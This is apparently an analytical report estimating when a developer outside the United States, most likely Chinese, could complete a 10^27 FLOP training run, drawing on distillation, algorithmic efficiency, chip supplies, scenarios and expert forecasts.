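A follower can skip research that others have already done. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers built their own within months, some with much less compute. Epoch AI's speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times its estimate for DeepSeek-R1. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

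Followers can also buy training material more cheaply. American companies pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same material to other developers months later at a much lower price.

Copying takes time, though. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving their models in the meantime. Followers also have to find out which details matter, which is partly why MiniMax and Zhipu still spend most of their research compute on experiments. Epoch AI concludes that copying is probably not enough to close a tenfold gap.

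### How much does distillation help?

Distillation is the most plausible explanation for an advantage that only followers have, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. It mainly reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, in which a developer must also generate the attempts that fail. A follower can instead train directly on the stronger model's successful answers.

That saving has grown as American companies have moved compute out of pretraining. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

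Distillation needs little data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than 1% of the compute Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2.

How well distillation works depends on the size of the student model. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs and tested them on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. R1 itself scored 79.8%. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation therefore doesn't remove the need for compute, because a developer still has to pretrain a fairly large model before that model can learn much from a very large one.

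Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold. The evidence is patchy, with enormous savings on some mathematics tests and much smaller savings on broader ones. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than on other work, and their developers still need to do some reinforcement learning themselves. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation helps start off a reasoning model but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

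Distillation could become less useful in 2027. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. Anthropic says new safeguards have since cut the data that distillers can harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese developers can also still learn from the models' code and their actions in customers' software, which have to stay visible even if Anthropic hides the reasoning.

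If the Institute for Progress is right and the safeguards hold, the lag should grow towards 13 months. But the new limits on renting chips took effect at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards or the limits caused any increase.

### What Chinese companies and officials say

The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3 and of training K3 on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Heffernan reports that China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Several leading Chinese developers dispute the broader claim that their progress depends on distillation.

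Moonshot's main defence is that only 37 days passed between the releases of Fable 5 and K3, which it argues is too little time to train a leading model, as the blogger ignacyr reports in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. The blogger also notes that the White House published no proof. Moonshot's argument is convincing for pretraining, which would have taken longer than 37 days. It is weaker for the last stages of training, which can be short, and it does not rule out the use of older Claude models.

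American and Chinese companies both have an interest in what people believe about distillation. Anthropic wants the US government to act against it, and Chinese companies have legal and commercial reasons to deny it. The Institute for Progress's August estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the American lead came from the American AI industry.

At least one Chinese company sees a drawback to distillation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang said that distillation could at best keep closing the gap with competitors and would make it hard to overtake them. The Information reported instead that ByteDance wanted the ban to avoid trouble with the White House.

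### Algorithmic progress

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given result every year. Ho and colleagues estimate the saving by measuring how fast b has risen at the frontier, about 0.297 a year, and dividing by k:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a result that took 10^27 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP a year later. The table also shows the slower, threefold rate used in Epoch AI's estimate of the longest sensible training run.

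| Time after the original run | Compute needed at 3-fold a year | Compute needed at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

The highest estimate for a Chinese model in Epoch AI's 2025 list is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer limited to that much compute could match a 10^27 FLOP model in a little under two years at the sixfold rate, or about three years at the threefold rate. The true rate is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

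The leaders also benefit from algorithmic progress. If a company repeats a 10^27 FLOP run a year later with methods six times as efficient, it gets a model that would previously have taken 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Algorithmic progress lets followers reach old results with less compute, but it does not by itself bring them closer to the new frontier.

Some methods may even favour the leaders, because they work better in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design might save only about 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but make a run four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks the transformer is a real example. If many methods behave this way, a developer restricted to 10^25 FLOP would gain less than sixfold a year from the improvements that American companies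 make at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

Nobody has measured how common this is in current models. Ho and colleagues assumed the yearly saving is the same at every scale because they did not have enough data to test it. The table is therefore more reliable for a developer just below 10^27 FLOP than for one using a hundredth as much compute.

### What a 10^27 FLOP run would say about a developer

Training compute is a poor way to rank models from different companies. The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates and ECI scores for several such models.

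| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much compute as R1 and scored about the same. Epoch AI's 2025 list has a higher figure for Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make the contrast larger. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, though Epoch AI calls both compute estimates speculative. The April version of Qwen3-235B scored 139.4, and Alibaba raised that by six points in three months with no change in Epoch AI's estimate of training compute.

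Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which also suggests that less compute does not necessarily mean a weaker model. A developer does not need a 10^27 FLOP run to build a leading model, and could complete one and still be well behind.

Compute is a better guide when the methods stay the same. If a Chinese developer moved from 3.6 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, a 28-fold increase, and had enough good data to use the extra compute, its model would gain about 0.56 units with k at 0.168. That is roughly what the frontier gains in a year. With the range of k from the Llama models, the gain equals 9 to 15 months of frontier progress. This is more than the present lag, but a run on a barely sufficient cluster would take nine months, and American models would improve during that time.

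A 10^27 FLOP run would also show that a developer could gather more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, keep them working together for months and pay more than a billion dollars. No developer outside the United States is known to have done anything close to this. A larger pretrained model would be a better student for distillation.

Completing one 10^27 FLOP run would be limited evidence of a country's total computing power. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares AI chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can make one excellent product, but not many. Similarly, a developer that took chips away from experiments and customers to complete the run might struggle to serve the model widely or develop the next one.

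## When could a developer outside the United States reach 10^27 FLOP?

A Chinese developer will probably be the first outside the United States to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run, most likely in 2029 or 2030. It could happen in 2028 if Chinese companies regain access to large numbers of foreign chips. Extrapolating from past training runs and counting the chips that developers are likely to have give similar dates, though both methods leave several years of uncertainty.

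### Extrapolating from the largest Chinese runs

GLM-4-Plus still has the highest training compute estimate of any Chinese model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but Zhipu released it in August 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a better guide to what Chinese developers can do now. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assumed 35 trillion training tokens and estimated that pretraining took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If Moonshot used the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning, the total would be about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

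ByteDance may already have started a larger run. In August 2026 Palyekar wrote for Reuters that, according to the Financial Times, ByteDance was pretraining a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters. Reuters could not verify this. If 5% of the parameters are active and ByteDance uses 50 trillion tokens, pretraining will take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would probably make it the first Chinese run above 10^26 FLOP. Pretraining typically lasts three to six months, followed by fine-tuning, so April 2027 is a reasonable guess for the release.

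The table shows when a Chinese model would reach 10^27 FLOP if the largest run grew at a constant rate from each starting point.

| Starting point | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25, August 2024 | June 2029 | September 2027 | September 2026 |
| Kimi K3, pretraining only, 2.4 × 10^25, July 2026 | December 2031 | December 2029 | November 2028 |
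| Kimi K3 with equal reinforcement learning, 4.8 × 10^25, July 2026 | December 2030 | April 2029 | June 2028 |
| ByteDance's model, assumed 1.5 × 10^26, April 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | June 2028 |

The threefold rate has the most historical support. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold for models from other countries. Fitting the trend differently gives 3.5-fold for China. The data end in January 2025.

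Growth has been slower since then. Training GLM-4 took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2024, so even the higher figure for Kimi K3 implies growth of only 1.7-fold a year over two and a half years. If ByteDance's model is the assumed size, the rate rises to about 2.2-fold. Individual companies can grow much faster for a while. Moonshot, for example, increased its pretraining compute eightfold between Kimi K2 and K3. But the twofold column deserves at least as much weight as the fivefold one, whose earliest date has already passed without any known Chinese run of that size.

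The lag behind American developers gives another rough estimate of the date. If ByteDance passes 10^26 FLOP in April 2027, it will be 26 months behind Grok 3. If an American developer first passed 10^27 FLOP in late 2026 and the lag stays the same, a Chinese developer would follow in early 2029.

### What Epoch AI's threshold model projects

In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models worldwide would exceed various levels of training compute. In its median scenario, the first models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after the first above 10^26, and more than 100 models exceed 10^27 FLOP by 2030.

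Epoch AI first estimated the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying the expected spending on its chips by their computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then used the past distribution of training compute to estimate how many other models would come close to the largest. In the median scenario, the biggest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030 and 11 models a year use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In the conservative scenario, spending levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year exceed that threshold.

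Even $30 billion is about twice the cost of a data centre that could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days, so the leading developers pass 10^27 in every scenario. The scenarios differ mainly in how many other developers also pass it. If only three models a year come within a tenth of the largest run, all three could easily be American.

Actual runs seem to have fallen behind the median scenario, in which the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. That rate gives about 7 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026 when projected from Grok 3, and about 6 × 10^27 when projected from GPT-4. The upper estimate for GPT-6 Astra in 16-bit arithmetic is only about 1 × 10^27.

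Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP helps explain the shortfall. Epoch AI assumed that more spending on hardware would mean larger individual runs, but these models do not fit that pattern. The disclosure also casts doubt on the assumed number of models near the frontier, because each of these models used less than a tenth of the compute of a 10^27 FLOP run.

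Another problem is that Epoch AI counts a model and its later versions as one if they share the same pretraining, as DeepSeek-V3 and R1 do. As developers put more of their compute into improving existing models, fewer new runs will qualify.

The projected worldwide count of 100 models above 10^27 FLOP by 2030 is a poor guide to how many will come from outside the United States. Seven of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list were foreign, and the same share of 100 would be about 21. The true number is likely to be much lower, because no foreign model is known to have passed even 10^26 FLOP and the chips needed become harder to get with each tenfold increase in compute.

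### Does China already have enough chips?

China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, several times the 290,000 needed to complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated the stock at 2.8 million. If all of these could work together at 40% utilisation, they would finish the run in about ten days.

These chips could not work together, because they are of many kinds and belong to many owners in several countries. The table shows what share of each group in ChinaTalk's breakdown a single nine-month run would need. It assumes 40% utilisation for Nvidia and rented chips and 20% for Huawei's.

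| Group of chips | H100-equivalents | Share needed for a nine-month run |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 10% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 499,000 | 43% |
| Smuggled, mostly Nvidia | 452,000 | 24% |
| Nvidia H20 | 224,000 | 48% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 202,000 | More than all of them |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 92% |

Smaller Chinese chip designers supplied another 200,000 or so H100-equivalents, but none had supplied enough for a run on its own. The H20 row is also less promising than it looks, because H20s are so weak that the run would need more than 700,000 of them.

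The rented chips looked like the easiest to gather in one place, at least until the American licensing rule of November 2026. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use them for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. Latency would matter if a run were split between China and Malaysia, but much less if all the chips were in Malaysia and only the instructions came from China. The rented chips were also in many separate data centres, which was a more serious obstacle.

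Chinese developers also seem to use only a small part of their computing power for training. ChinaTalk's companion estimate, based on demand, puts all AI training in China at about 298 million H100-hours a year, while a 10^27 FLOP run takes about 690 million. The estimate scales up DeepSeek's published figures using guesses about some 20 other companies and state bodies, so it could be far off. But even if Chinese developers did twice as much training as estimated, a 10^27 FLOP run would take more computing power than all their training in a year.

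Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say a final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute a laboratory needs to develop a model. At one fifth, developing a 10^27 FLOP model would take about 3.4 billion H100-hours, or nearly 400,000 H100s running for a year. That is about a seventh of ChinaTalk's total for China. The experiments could run on other chips at other sites, but the same company would have to pay for them.

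American developers have not needed such a large share of their country's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, frontier labs were using less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had only about 8.5%. A Chinese company with the same share of China's chips would have about 238,000 H100-equivalents. Half of those could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in a little over eight months at 40% utilisation.

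ByteDance probably has a larger share than that, because its planned spending of up to $70 billion is about half of Rhodium Group's estimate for all Chinese AI infrastructure in 2026. It may already own or rent enough chips for a 10^27 FLOP run. But many of them run Doubao and video recommendations, and ByteDance is not known to have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents of one kind in one place. The main obstacle is therefore gathering enough chips of one kind in one place, which would take money, new data centres and a decision to do it.

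### Three Chinese scenarios

The table gives the most likely developer in each case and the date it would finish training. The dates are rough judgements based on the supply figures and assume that the developer wants to try.

| Scenario | Likeliest developer | Date range | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips only | ByteDance | Mid-2029 to end of 2030 | Memory production falls well short of forecasts |
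| Continued access to foreign chips | ByteDance | Early 2028 to mid-2029 | Either government blocks the chips |
| State-directed pooling | DeepSeek | Late 2028 to end of 2029 | Beijing divides chips among many developers |

A developer using only Chinese chips could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in autumn 2029 if it bought the chips during 2028 and started training around the end of that year. A nine-month run at 20% utilisation would take about 430,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. That is a little over a fifth of what Huawei could produce in 2028 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which is just under 1 million H100-equivalents. By 2030, the same cluster would take less than 3% of Huawei's annual production, even on the lower estimate of its output.

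ByteDance is best placed to outbid other customers. At Huawei's September 2026 price, 430,000 950DTs would cost about $16 billion, less than a quarter of ByteDance's maximum annual spending. ByteDance has also signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the memory maker CXMT, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, though some or all of the agreement could be for ordinary server memory.

Huawei could finish slightly earlier if it trained the model itself. Its Wuhu campus is expected to have about 151,000 H100-equivalents by December 2027, which could complete the run in about 13 months at 20% utilisation. But the run would occupy a whole campus that Huawei could otherwise rent to customers. Its planned SuperCluster would be faster, but Huawei is not known to have built one.

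This scenario is sensitive to how well the chips work together. If utilisation were only 12%, the low end of the range for large Ascend clusters, the run would need more than a third of Huawei's 2028 output and could easily be delayed until late 2030. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found that six leading Chinese developers still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. Blablová and Rahman expected developers to accept the extra cost of training on Chinese chips when they could not get Western ones.

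**Continued access to foreign chips.** Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*. If these were GB300s, as the White House alleges, the same cluster could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about 19 months at 40% utilisation. A cluster slightly more than twice as large could do it in nine months. If the chips were closer to H100s in performance, the original cluster would take about four years.

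ByteDance could reach 10^27 FLOP sooner than Moonshot because it can buy more chips. Suppose that in the first half of 2027 Beijing let it import 200,000 of the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong. If ByteDance had them running by the end of the year, it could finish the training run around the end of May 2028. An earlier finish would require a cluster that is already partly built. ByteDance might also get an American licence to keep renting large clusters, such as one from Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

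Better Nvidia chips would make the run easier still. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that a training cluster of B30As, reduced Blackwell chips that Nvidia had proposed for China, would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, and that state subsidies could easily cover the difference. But if the AI Overwatch Act becomes law, it will rule out this route until mid-2028 at the earliest.

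Either government could prevent this scenario, as the H200s held up in Hong Kong show. Smuggling could supply a smaller cluster, but a single buyer of 100,000 chips would be hard to hide.

The Chinese government could pool compute by ordering companies to give up chips they already have. Huawei has installed more than 1,000 CloudMatrix systems, and about 740 of them could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in nine months at 20% utilisation. Moving most of these systems to one site would interrupt many of the services that depend on them. The government would find it easier to direct newly made chips to one developer, or to lend it a large campus such as Horinger.

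DeepSeek is the most likely choice. It already designs its models to run on Ascend chips, and ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists a report that China's state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead DeepSeek's financing round. This would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese language-model company. If DeepSeek received all of Horinger in early 2028, it could complete pretraining there, using half of the 10^27 FLOP, in about seven months and finish the reinforcement learning at other sites by the end of the year. Waiting for a new campus would delay completion until 2029.

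Pooling does not create chips, so it would bring the domestic scenario forward by about a year at most. It is also the least likely of the three. Beijing's planned $295 billion network would spread computing power across many hubs, and state investors have so far put more money into chipmakers than into model developers. A large state investment in DeepSeek would be a sign of change, but it would not by itself give DeepSeek other companies' chips.

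### How the two methods compare

The scenarios match the extrapolations fairly well. If training compute grows two- to threefold a year from Kimi K3's 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, it would reach 10^27 FLOP between April 2029 and December 2030, almost the same range as in the scenario with only Chinese chips. Fivefold annual growth would reach it in June 2028, which is plausible only with foreign chips. Reaching it by the end of 2027 would take about eightfold annual growth, and no Chinese developer is known to have the hardware for that.

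This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Chinese developers have so far used such a small share of their chips for any one run that a single company could break the trend by concentrating its chips on one run. A reasonable estimate is a 25% chance that a Chinese developer completes a 10^27 FLOP run by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2029 and 75% by the end of 2030. Outsiders might learn of such a run only months later, if at all.

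### Europe and South Korea

Mistral is the European developer most likely to reach 10^27 FLOP, probably between 2029 and 2031. If it reached its target of 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and kept half for its own research, it could finish a training run of that size in late 2028. That date is optimistic because Mistral has not yet raised enough money to meet the target. If its training compute grew threefold a year from Large 4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in May 2030. Fivefold annual growth would bring the date forward to March 2029. The plan would fail if Mistral had to sell most of its capacity to customers to pay for the data centres.

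South Korea is further from 10^27 FLOP. SK Telecom's A.X K2 used 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, so even fivefold growth each year would take four years to reach 10^27. The government's new programme could shorten that, since its 10,000 Rubin chips could finish the run in under a year in 8-bit arithmetic. If they all arrived by the end of 2027 and went to one developer, the run could end in late 2028. A date from 2029 to 2031 is more realistic. SK Telecom is the most likely developer because its parent group is due to receive up to 50,000 Nvidia chips. If the government divides its chips among several teams again, South Korea will probably not reach 10^27 this decade.

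G42 in the United Arab Emirates could reach 10^27 FLOP before either of them if it installed all the chips it is licensed to buy and used them to train one model, but it has shown little sign of wanting to do so.

### What experts have forecast

The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports what prominent Chinese researchers said about competing with the United States at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He thought China could catch up in three to five years, but saw the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle.

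These forecasts are about overtaking the United States, which is much harder than reaching a fixed amount of training compute. A Chinese developer will probably first reach 10^27 FLOP during the period Lin's forecast covers, January 2029 to January 2031. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the first models above 10^28 FLOP appear in 2028. Even if they appear a year or two later, a Chinese run of 10^27 FLOP could be a tenth the size of the largest American one, and Lin's forecast could still be right.

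Tang's warning is consistent with Epoch AI's older growth rates. If Chinese runs grow 2.9-fold a year and others 4.8-fold, the gap widens by about two-thirds a year. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the overall gap in computing power was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It was less certain about the longer run.

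Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 to 100,000 Chinese chips of the Ascend 950 class, available for much of a year, could support the development of a model on the scale of Kimi K3. A 10^27 FLOP run would take about 42 times as much compute as K3's pretraining, so their estimate suggests that a run of that size on Chinese chips alone would come well after 2027.

### Would developers want such a run?

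A developer with scarce chips may have better uses for them than a 10^27 FLOP training run. Even at the slower, threefold rate of algorithmic progress, several Chinese developers could match the result of a 2026 run of that size by 2029 with about as much compute as they use now. They would need 10^27 FLOP only to compete with the models that American companies will be training by then.

The resulting model could also be too expensive to serve. If a developer used all 10^27 FLOP to pretrain on 35 trillion tokens, the model would have about 4.8 trillion active parameters, and generating each token would take 46 times as much arithmetic as with Kimi K3. Training on the same data four times would cut the number of active parameters to 1.2 trillion. A developer would more likely put much of the compute into reinforcement learning, which improves a model without making it larger.

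A model's large size is a particular drawback for companies that release open models. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that most Chinese developers publish their models and charge low prices, which helps them gain users and learn from how others adapt their work. People had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, but few of those people could run a model with trillions of active parameters, let alone adapt it.

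ByteDance has stronger reasons to want a very large model. It reportedly intends its 10-trillion-parameter model to rival Anthropic's Mythos, and it has reportedly banned distilling other companies' models, so it has to do more of the training itself. It could also distil its own large model into smaller ones for Doubao's users instead of serving the large one to everyone.

The run will also become cheaper for anyone who can buy new chips. Epoch AI expected computing power per dollar to improve about 1.3-fold a year, which would cut the rental cost from $1.4–2.1 billion to roughly $640–960 million in three years. At that price, Mistral or a Korean company might train at this scale as part of its normal model development. Chinese developers will benefit less if export controls keep them paying two or three times the normal price for chips.
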